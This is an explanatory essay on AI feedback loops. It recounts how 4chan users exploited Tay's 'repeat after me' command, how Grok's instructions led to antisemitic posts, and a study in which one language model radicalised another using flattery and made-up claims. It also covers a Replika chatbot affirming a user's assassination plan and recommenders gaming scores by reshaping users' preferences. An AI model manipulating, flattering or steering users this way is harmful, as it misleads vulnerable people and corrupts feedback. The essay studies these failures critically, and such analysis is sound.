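# How AI systems influence human behaviour at scale, and why their designers' blind spots matter

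## How a chatbot can learn from its users and influence them in return

Many AI systems learn from the people who use them. A video app records which clips someone watches to the end and uses that record to choose the next ones, and a company that runs a chatbot may collect its users' ratings and train the next version on them. These systems also change their users, since what people read and hear affects what they believe, want and do. This influence is called steering, whether or not anyone intended it. Learning and steering together form a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its users' behaviour and that behaviour becomes input for the system's next output. The loop can help people find things they value, but it can also amplify a prejudice or a false belief that the designers never thought about.

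Users' influence on a system is easier to see than the system's influence on them. The usual example of users influencing a system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took down within a day.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Tay wrote like an American woman in her late teens or early twenties, with slang, emojis and cheek. Neff and Nagy (2016) write in *Talking to Bots* that it told jokes, gave horoscopes, played games such as Two Truths and a Lie, and commented on users' selfies. A Microsoft researcher who worked on Tay described it as entertainment. It was therefore a novelty chatbot, a conversational program that people use for amusement and whose makers do not expect anyone to act on its output.

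Before launching Tay, Microsoft trained it on public data and on material by improvisational comedians. After the launch, Tay also drew on what people wrote to it, first parroting their comments and then generating its own answers from all its interactions, according to HeraldNet's *Microsoft takes bot ‘Tay’ offline after offensive remarks* (2016). Tay used the technology of XiaoIce, Microsoft's older chatbot for China. Neff and Nagy write that both programs could store past conversations, search them for a situation like the present one, and rank the possible replies.

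Microsoft expected Tay to get better at conversation as users gave it more material, according to Vanian (2016) in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. On launch day, a Tay developer told BuzzFeed that the bot got smarter the more one talked to it (Walker, 2016). The head of the XiaoIce team in Beijing was just as confident about XiaoIce, which he or she said had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop" and could only improve.

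The best timeline of what happened next comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author had worked with corporate software teams and pieced the day together from tweets and forum posts. At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. For almost six hours they baited the bot more or less at random, which amused them but, in the blogger's reading, did it no lasting damage. At about 16:50, a Twitter user stumbled on an undocumented command that let anyone make Tay post whatever they typed after "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody had put instructions on /pol/, with a worked example.

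The tweets that followed included support for Nazis, sexual comments, and insults aimed at women and black people, according to the AFP report *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). Microsoft deleted them, but screenshots were already circulating. The company took the account offline after sixteen hours. It came back a week later, and Microsoft quickly took it down again. Neff and Nagy put Tay's output at more than 93,000 tweets, while New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives over 96,000. Either figure is roughly a hundred tweets a minute over the sixteen hours, too many for anyone to read before they went out.

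It is less clear how much of this Tay had learned from its users. Tay sent some offensive tweets without being told to "repeat after me". When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied that it was made up. New America sensibly points out that such a reply does not show an ideology, because the program could recognise "Holocaust" as a noun and pull up words associated with it but had no grasp of the event. Those associations may have come from users. PromptRiskDB, an online database of attacks on AI systems, draws on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks, to report that attackers skewed Tay's data with the "repeat after me" function and that Tay then produced the same language, unprompted, in conversations with innocent users. Exploring Possibility Space at first made the same claim, but withdrew it after looking for cases in which planted text had resurfaced later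 and finding none.

He acknowledged that he had only public tweets to work from, and Microsoft described Tay's training material only in vague terms. Some critics suggested at the time that an unprompted slur could also have come from training data collected before Tay's launch. There is therefore good evidence that users got Tay to repeat their words, and that Tay generated some of its vile replies itself. It is possible but unproven that Twitter users retrained Tay into a bigot within a day, as the story is usually told.

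### What Microsoft missed

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction*, a blog post by the company's head of research, Peter Lee, appeared two days after the launch. In it, Lee apologised but also defended his team's preparation, which had included extensive filtering, studies with varied groups of users, and stress tests. The team also had a precedent in XiaoIce, a chatbot used by some 40 million people in China (Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users). Lee wrote that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this specific attack.

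That phrase describes a blind spot, which is a way a system can fail that its designers did not foresee and their tests do not look for. Microsoft tested Tay at some length, but mostly to see whether ordinary people would enjoy using it. A bot can do very well on such tests even if any stranger can dictate its posts.

Many people thought Tay's failure was foreseeable. The game designer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, wrote that designers have failed if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Caroline Sinders, a design critic, called a bot that people can teach to be racist a design flaw, and thought it a large oversight to release one on Twitter, given the platform's record of harassment. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study that had already found that people talking to chatbots tended to dominate them, insult them and assume that they were stupid. The "repeat after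 me" command also existed before Tay. Following a reader's tip, Exploring Possibility Space identified rules for it written for ALICE, a much older chatbot.

Microsoft clearly also knew that users might try to draw Tay into offensive talk, because the company had prepared answers for some sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, a black man whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014. But nobody seems to have imagined or checked this particular route. The blogger, who had no access to the code, suspects that the command was left over from early development, when only engineers talked to Tay and wanted a quick way to feed it text. If he is right, more practice against trolls might not have caught it, but an inventory of the bot's built-in rules would have.

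A blind spot depends on where the designers looked, so other people may still have been able to see the problem. Quinn and Sinders knew this kind of failure well from experience, and Microsoft could have asked people like them beforehand. Lee concluded instead that developers cannot fully predict misuse and have to learn partly in public, a position that also has critics.

XiaoIce's good record was real evidence, but it came from a different setting and may have made the blind spot worse. Neff and Nagy note that functionally similar code behaved well on Chinese social networks, which are less public, and badly on an American platform with an established culture of pranks and harassment. Millions of conversations in the first setting were little help in predicting how the code would respond to a few thousand hostile ones in the second.

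Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, attribute the trouble to the type of product. They define "learning software" as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions, and argue that its developers have an additional burden of care once the public uses it. The argument is strong because, unlike with ordinary software, strangers continue to shape the program after its last test, and the developer has chosen to let them. The worry is greater if the software does something more important than chat.

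### Repetition, context and retraining

"Learning from users" covers three different processes, and the arguments over Tay are partly arguments about which of them took place.

The simplest way for a chatbot to pick up language from its users is to repeat what they type. The user supplies the words and the system posts them, but nothing inside the system changes. The harm comes from the words appearing under a large company's name, and removing the repeat command prevents it.

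The chatbots that came after Tay run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Each reply depends on the model's context, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and sometimes other material such as the posts in a thread. Hateful context makes a hateful reply more likely. It doesn't change the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, so the effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the same material is in the context again.

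The deepest way a chatbot can learn from its users is through retraining, in which the developer or an automatic process adjusts the system itself using what people have said or approved of. One user's influence can then reach everyone else. Exploring Possibility Space reproduces a small example from a hobbyist whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. Using the logs, he traced the change to one particularly vitriolic person. He left the bot running, and months later, after many conversations with other people, it was much better but still occasionally made racist remarks.

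Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, shows how context can change a chatbot's behaviour. It answers people publicly on Musk's social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update from the night before, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said the update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for sixteen hours. Its engineers found the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing variations. Those lines instructed Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending politically correct people, to take in the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer, and to write human and engaging replies.

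None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, they caused Grok to prioritise matching the earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, and to override its values in order to be engaging. Its replies were ordinary in ordinary threads but reinforced extremists when they had posted first. This blind spot is similar to Tay's, because each line looks like harmless style advice until one considers the tone of the posts Grok will match.

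xAI's account is a company's explanation of its own failure, and other evidence complicates it. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had openly changed Grok's published instructions so that it would not shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that the training material probably played a part too. Musk himself complained a few days later that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model, in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces. The likeliest reading is that the instructions and the threads drew out something that training had already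 put there. Context explains why it came out on that day and in those threads.

### An experiment on what conversation alone can do

With Grok, it is hard to separate the effect of the context from everything else. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, isolated it by having one language model try to influence another. Both were copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that was old by 2026. One copy, the target, played a person. The researchers wrote 3,309 personas for it, each based on one respondent's answers to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. They instructed the other copy, the influencer, to make the target's beliefs more extreme.

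Each run began with small talk, during which the influencer identified a belief that mattered to the target, such as the value of spending time outdoors. The target also picked the one it cared about least from ten statements of mild preference (mountains versus beaches, tea versus coffee). The two then talked for 30 turns. The influencer tried to influence the important belief in the "resonance" condition and the unimportant one in the "persuasion" condition. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

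Every five turns the researchers put six questions to the target, outside the conversation so that the answers could not colour it. How important is the belief? How warmly do you feel towards its supporters, and how warmly towards its opponents? How much money a month would you give to support it, and how many hours a week would you spend on it? Would you join a protest that might turn violent? Would you go to war for it? To compare the conditions they calculated, for each measure,

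Δ = (R_U − R_C) − (P_U − P_C)

where R is the score under resonance and P the score under persuasion, U marks the runs in which the influencer pushed by any means it liked, and C marks the neutral controls. A positive Δ means that building on an existing belief moved the target further than promoting an unimportant one, after subtracting what neutral talk would have done anyway.

Persuasion raised all six measures above the control, although willingness to join a violent protest first fell in both groups and edged ahead only after about ten turns. Resonance did more on every measure. It also spilled over: the target became more extreme about a second belief that sat close to the first, while the unimportant belief hardly moved. Seven specific tactics, flattery and made-up claims among them, all worked, and none came out best across the board. The main pattern held in a second model, Qwen3-8B.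 (The main text speaks of two further models, but the appendix gives results for only that one.)

The size of these effects may be overstated. The influencer's instructions gave it figures for its own attitudes: 100 degrees of warmth for supporters and zero for opponents, 80 hours a week, and $10,000 a month. The neutral influencer's figures were 50 and 50, no hours and no money. The questionnaire measures nearly the same quantities, so a target that merely repeated numbers from the conversation would look radicalised. Seckin and colleagues considered the possibility of drifting numbers or mere agreeableness, and offer the spillover to a second belief as evidence against it. That helps somewhat, but the second belief was often nearly a paraphrase of the first, and a model that echoes its partner on one could easily do so on the other.

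They also say that the study is about AI agents and does not show how vulnerable people are. It shows that a conversation can move a model's stated attitudes a long way without retraining, most easily in the direction they already leaned. An assistant that adopts its user's opinions would start with such a lean.

### The whole loop

In all these cases something passes into the system from whoever is talking to it. The full loop has four steps.

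1. The system observes. It records what a person does: the words typed, the posts opened, the seconds spent on a video, a thumbs-up.
2. The system adapts. It may do this through its context or through retraining, or just by updating its estimate of what this person likes.
3. The system presents something, such as a reply, a ranked list of posts or a recommendation.
4. The person responds by believing it or not, answering, coming back tomorrow or leaving. The response is what the system observes next.

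The loop's direction depends on the system's objective, the quantity it is trained or tuned to increase. In many consumer products that quantity is engagement, or how much people use and react to the product, measured by clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes Microsoft's statement after the offensive tweets, which called Tay a project "designed for human engagement". Grok's old instructions included an explicit request for engaging replies. A written request is looser than a number that training pushes upward, but both favour replies that people react to, whether because they are useful or because they are outrageous.

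Tay mainly shows the first three steps. Its attackers already had their views or their taste for mischief, and there is no sign that the bot gave them new ones. The fourth step appears in a small way, since every outrageous tweet earned laughs on 4chan, which encouraged more attempts. Nobody seems to have studied whether Tay changed what its other followers thought. Neff and Nagy analysed 1,000 tweets about the bot and found that people saw it either as a victim of human nastiness or as a threat to humanity, but this shows little beyond their opinion of Tay. Raicu (2022), in *Learning from Tay’s Encounter with Social Media*, writes that users spoiled Tay's "character" but that social media platforms also affect the characters of their users, and she asks what habits the platforms encourage.

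Suppose a woman stops scrolling for a few seconds at a post about a burglary two streets away. Her feed registers the pause and places the next crime story a little higher. She reads that one as well. After a month she sees several a day, and she has come to think the town is dangerous, although the number of burglaries there has not changed. She now searches for crime news herself and comments on it, which is much stronger evidence that she wants crime news than her first short pause was.

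Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether he was right to walk out of his brother's wedding. The assistant tells him that his feelings are valid and that he was protecting his boundaries. He gives the answer a thumbs-up and does not call his brother. A week later he returns to the same conversation and describes the quarrel in harsher terms, some of them phrases he picked up from the assistant. The assistant bases its next answer on this harsher account. If the developer later trains the model on ratings like his, other users will get the same kind of answer.

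## Why the same blind spot does more harm in a system that guides decisions

Four days after Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay, Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, asked what would happen when AI systems with more important jobs than tweeting learn bad behaviour from the people they interact with. He thought the problem was more urgent in an educational tool or an autonomous weapon than in a social media chatbot, presumably because the damage could be more severe. A mistake in a system that guides decisions can also do more harm because more people act on it and because it takes longer to notice.

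Scherer was mainly interested in who was to blame. He noticed that the press mostly blamed the trolls who had taught Tay, and he had some sympathy for going easy on designers. Designers can hardly write down every rule of politeness, since the rules vary between situations and cultures and change over time. Restrictions that stop a system from learning bad things may also stop it from learning good ones. A notice asking people not to teach Tay racism would not have deterred anyone who wanted to.

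It is not always possible or fair, though, to blame the people a system learned from. It may be impossible to find out where the system learned a behaviour, and if the behaviour came from thousands of small contributions, it seems unfair to hold any one contributor responsible. People can also teach a system something bad by accident, because the system misses the nuance of a situation or because they do not know that it is learning from them. Scherer expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from this kind of corruption.

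People or institutions use a decision-guiding system's output to choose what to read, believe or do. When such a system goes wrong, there are often no obvious culprits, unlike in Tay's case. The system may learn from loan records, hospital bills or clicks, and most of the people who produce that data are just going about their lives.

### What the harm depends on

The expected harm from a blind spot is roughly the product of five quantities:

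harm = reach × failure rate × share who act × harm per act × time until correction

Reach is the number of people who use the system in a week. If each person has one conversation, the failure rate is the share of conversations that contain a bad recommendation. The time until correction is the number of weeks before somebody notices and fixes the fault.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has 100 million users who each have one conversation with it a week, and that it recommends something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. That makes 10,000 harmful recommendations a week, and if people follow 20% of them, the result is 2,000 harmful acts. Now suppose that a novelty chatbot has the same usage and the same flaw, but people follow only 0.1% of its harmful recommendations because they use it for entertainment. The result is then ten harmful acts a week.

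| Invented figures | Novelty chatbot | Decision-guiding system |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users, one conversation each | 100 million | 100 million |
| Conversations with a bad recommendation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of bad recommendations that people follow | 0.1% | 20% |
| Harmful acts a week | 10 | 2,000 |
| Weeks until correction | 1 | 26 |
| Harmful acts in total | 10 | 52,000 |

The designers made the same mistake in both products, and both would get the same score on a test that counts bad outputs. But the decision-guiding system leads to 5,200 times as many harmful acts, and that figure doesn't account for how bad each act is.

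The 26 weeks are a guess, but a longer delay is plausible. Tay's tweets were public and outrageous, and screenshots spread within hours. Bad advice about a pension or a medicine reads much like good advice. The person who follows it may suffer the consequences years later and not connect them with a conversation they have forgotten.

The formula is crude. It leaves out harm that occurs without anyone acting on the system's output, such as insults, which were most of the harm Tay did. It also ignores how the factors affect one another. People probably check a system less when they find it reliable, so as the failure rate falls, they may act on a larger share of the remaining failures. And the formula counts only harm. A system that gives one bad recommendation in 10,000 conversations may give thousands of good ones, and judging it fairly requires considering what people would have relied on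 instead.

### How often people follow wrong advice

People may act on a chatbot's mistakes even though it is widely known that chatbots make them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether they do in three experiments with 1,372 people.

The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as much as they liked. The researchers secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short, confident explanation. The model was already old, but that matters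 little because the researchers planted the errors.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, some with an assistant. Those who had it opened it for a little over half the puzzles. They adopted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and only 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Those with the assistant were also almost 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

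The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have reached the tempting answer by themselves. The fall in accuracy is a fairer measure. Accuracy dropped by about 14 points on the puzzles with a faulty assistant, and people opened it for only 53% of those. Assuming the assistant had no effect when it stayed closed, accuracy dropped by about 27 points when people opened it. On balance, then, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one in roughly a quarter of consultations. This is close to the invented 20% above, although nobody in this experiment lost anything by being wrong.

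Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately use a tool for part of their own reasoning. They count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but they cannot tell from their data whether a participant had read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, which would be a different failing. Shaw thinks people defer because AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely admits that a subject is outside its area (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The experiments did not vary how confident the assistant sounded, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

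People take more care when something depends on the answer. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. Even so, they followed most of its wrong answers. Because the experiment introduced money and feedback together, we can't tell which had more effect. This matters for real decisions because someone choosing a treatment or a mortgage has a lot at stake but doesn't quickly find out whether the last piece of advice was right.

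Time pressure made people worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. When the researchers pooled all three experiments, people with a 30-second limit rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its errors, and those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

These experiments used small puzzles with known answers, and people may act quite differently in a conversation about a divorce or a rash. But everyone in the experiments had the final choice, so the results count against the idea that users will catch most errors if the system leaves the decision to them.

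### When everyone has the same adviser

Human advisers give bad advice too, and people follow it. A widely used AI system differs in the way its errors are spread.

If 1,000 advisers have equal numbers of clients, and each adviser independently has a 5% chance of being wrong about some question, about 50 of them will be wrong, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. Bad advice then reaches about 5% of clients. If a single adviser with the same 5% chance of being wrong serves all the clients instead, the expected share who get bad advice is still 5%, but there is a 95% chance that nobody gets it and a 5% chance that everybody does.

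Relying on a single adviser makes the worst case larger and also makes errors harder to notice. A client of one of the thousand advisers can ask another, who will be right 95% of the time, and if the two disagree, the client has a warning. Clients of the single adviser who compare the advice they received will find that it was the same and may take that as confirmation, so a shared error tends to last longer. Some losses also grow faster than the number of people who make the mistake, as when everyone tries to sell the same shares on the same day.

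A language model's answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance, and people can choose between competing models, so a model is not quite a single adviser. Real cases lie between the two extremes.

When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that a single vendor offers to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest available candidate in its own ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural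 conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does best to adopt the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one person, one firm after the other, from a pool that includes one outstanding candidate. Each firm's own evaluator ranks her first 70% of the time. If the evaluators judge independently, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) that at least one of them ranks her first and a firm hires her. The algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time and second in half of the remaining cases. If both firms use it, one of them hires her whenever she is in its top two, which is 90% of the time. Together the firms do slightly worse with the more accurate tool because the second firm no longer independently assesses the people the first firm passed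 over.

Neither firm has a reason to go back, however. With both using the algorithm, each has a 45% chance of hiring her. A firm that returned alone to its own evaluator would have a chance of ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.7 = 42%. And if the other firm were still using its evaluator, adopting the algorithm would raise a firm's chance from 45.5% to 52%. (These sums ignore the small chance that two rankings go wrong in favour of the same weaker candidate.)

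The theorem shows that such a level of accuracy exists, but not how often real algorithms are at that level. A much more accurate algorithm would benefit both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the total loss can be in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Even a small total loss can fall heavily on particular people, if every firm turns down the same applicant for the same bad reason. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this with a ratio:

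H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

If two systems each fail 10% of people independently, both will fail the same 1% of people. If both fail the same 3% instead, H is 3, meaning that they fail the same people three times as often as expected by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on credit and census records. In some sets, the models all learned from the same people's records, and in others they learned from different people's records from the same dataset. Sharing records generally raised H, although not in every comparison. Error rates were nearly identical either way, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect. In the census data, H was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so a standard check for racial bias could have missed the effect too.

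The researchers' results for shared models were mixed. In tests on photographs, systems built on a common base model were less likely to fail the same people than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers' systems also predicted different things about each person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance, which is quite different from several employers judging one application. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of people being shut out everywhere, and objects to settling the question by a quick analogy with farming.

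The evidence supports the modest claim that systems with shared parts can fail the same people, and that their accuracy figures will not reveal it. Such sharing is common. Bommasani and colleagues mention that more than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one hiring software vendor, HireVue.

### A health score that predicted spending

The best-documented case of a blind spot in a decision-guiding system comes from American hospitals. Many run extra-care programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so the hospitals use commercial software to give each patient a risk score and find those who need help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

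The bias arose because the developers wanted to know how ill patients were going to be but had the software predict how much they would cost. Sicker patients usually cost more. However, Black patients had poorer access to care, so the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the software treated their lower bills as a sign of better health. Among patients it classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected for extra help, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

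This one product reaches 70 million US patients a year, and all such software reaches 150 to 200 million, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slide presentation of the study. The failure was also systematic, unlike the one-in-10,000 error in the example above. Hospitals used the scores routinely, and patients could not be sceptical of scores they never saw. Those who missed out on a place may not have known that the programme existed.

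Ordinary testing would not have helped much. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so comparing its predictions with the eventual bills would have revealed nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly concludes that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The developers' blind spot was in their choice of what to predict, and finding it required comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness.

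Scherer's doubts about blaming the teachers apply here too. The software learned from bills, and the patients, doctors and clerks whose actions produced them were not trying to teach it anything. The bills reflected unequal access to care, and the software passed that inequality on to the next set of decisions.

The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer's team warned that the findings might not hold elsewhere. The same article reports that the team later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm. Other researchers have since used the case to test ways of catching such errors. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes one that could identify a less biased quantity to predict, using the records of only 1,024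 patients. A later re-analysis, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, observes that risk tools of this sort are often designed to predict spending, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one product.

### Where the distinction gets blurred

Decision-guiding systems also have advantages, some of which come from the same features that make their errors dangerous. A hospital that buys a risk score can demand evidence and test the software on past patients, whereas few people would bother to audit a joke bot. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the error because the hospital had kept both the scores and the medical records. One correction to shared software also reaches everyone who uses it, and there is no equivalent way to correct a thousand biased doctors.

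People may also do worse without the system. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people solved 46% of the puzzles without the assistant and about 51% with it, averaging across its right and wrong answers. So even an assistant that was wrong half the time did slightly more good than harm. People would have broken even with an assistant that was right only about 36% of the time, if they had trusted it just as much. The assistant helped partly because the puzzles were chosen to trip people up, and this comparison doesn't cover decisions where one bad error outweighs many small gains.

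Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found 21% of firms were responsible for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Human bias in hiring is evidently common but uneven, so an applicant whom one manager rejects unfairly can try a firm with a less biased manager. If many firms used the same software, it could reduce total bias and still leave some people rejected everywhere they apply.

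The distinction is also weaker because people sometimes act on what they hear from a product that was never meant to guide them. On Christmas morning 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. Just over three weeks earlier, he had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one he called Sarai. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes their conversations in detail.

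Chail told the chatbot, Sarai, early on that he was an assassin. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied "that's very wise", according to extracts the prosecution read out and The Journal reported. On 22 December he asked if he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. When he told it on Christmas Eve that he would die the next day, it said it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death. He later told a psychiatrist that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

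Two of the psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot had played a part. One, in charge of Chail's treatment, believed that his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. The other, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

The chatbot did not give Chail the idea, though. Hilliard found that he had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November, before he joined the app. The chatbot had also told him, earlier in December, that his purpose was to live. In a police interview, he said that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, realised that he was not a killer, and walked up to an officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why he gave up the plan. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and a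 further five on licence, and ordered that he stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison.

Chail consulted a companion app about the timing of an attack and took its answer seriously. Replika's purpose was closer to Tay's than to that of a hospital's risk score, but for Chail it had become a system that guided decisions. The court was deciding how culpable he was, so its findings don't measure the chatbot's effect. It is unclear whether he would have stayed at home without Sarai, and a single case cannot show how common such an effect is.

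Whether a system belongs in that category therefore depends on how people use it, whatever its maker calls it. Most people may use a program as a toy while a few rely on it for advice, and an average over all users would hide those few, who are the most likely to act on a bad reply. Use can also change over time. Someone who downloads a chatbot for company may start asking it about a medicine or a family quarrel, though the developer may have tested it only as entertainment.

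## How a system can score better by changing its users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about what its users like. Its score also goes up if the users become easier to predict, perhaps because people with unusual tastes leave, or because those who stay come to like the same few topics. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe both routes and warn that the problem can arise wherever a system learns from human feedback. For example, an assistant that learns from ratings can get higher ratings by giving better answers, or by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

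A system can change its users without anyone intending it to. Its designers ask only for accuracy or approval, and the score they see doesn't show how the system achieved it. Krueger and colleagues consider it cheating when a news recommendation algorithm changes its users, because the algorithm has altered the task instead of solving it. But users can also change when a company is only keeping its model up to date.

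### Retraining on data that the model has shaped

When a predictive model's errors grow, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the model itself changes the data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

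In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that appear once people are living with the model θ. Retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z from D(θₜ)

where ℓ is the loss, a penalty for each error. In other words, the company collects data while the current model is in use, and then picks the model that would have made the smallest errors on those data. A model is at a stable point if this procedure returns it unchanged.

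Suppose a news app predicts how strongly its readers favour some policy, on an open-ended scale, and chooses articles to suit the prediction. The articles influence the readers, so their average view is 1 + 0.5 × the app's last prediction. If the app first predicts 0, retraining goes as follows.

| Round | Prediction in use | Average view that results | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
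| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An engineer who watches the error will see it halve every round and conclude that retraining works. The final model predicts the average view perfectly, but that view is double what it would have been without the app's influence. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a stable model as one that "appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to". This model appears optimal because its error is measured against views the app has already influenced.

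More generally, suppose the average view is a + b × the last prediction, where a is the original view. If b is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining settles at a/(1 − b). That is twice the original view when b is 0.5 and ten times when b is 0.9, so a loop that settles can still change people a great deal. When b is 1, the view rises by a every round and never settles.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

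ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. The curvature of the loss around its lowest point is measured by γ, and when γ is large, the loss rises quickly as the model moves away from the best one. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For the squared error in the news app example, γ and β both equal 2, so the threshold is 1. The app converges because its ε of 0.5 is below that threshold.

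If people react too strongly to predictions, there may be no stable point. In one of the paper's examples, any prediction of at least ½ makes the outcome 0 and any lower prediction makes it 1, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The same would happen with a traffic app if every driver avoided the roads where it forecast a jam. The jam would not happen, the retrained app would forecast a clear road, and all the drivers would return.

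### When the lowest error comes from a wrong prediction

Nothing in the news app example rewards the model for moving its readers. Each round simply fits the latest data. However, Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model need not have the lowest error, once one takes into account that each model brings about its own data. They call a model's average error on those data its performative risk:

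PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z from D(θ)

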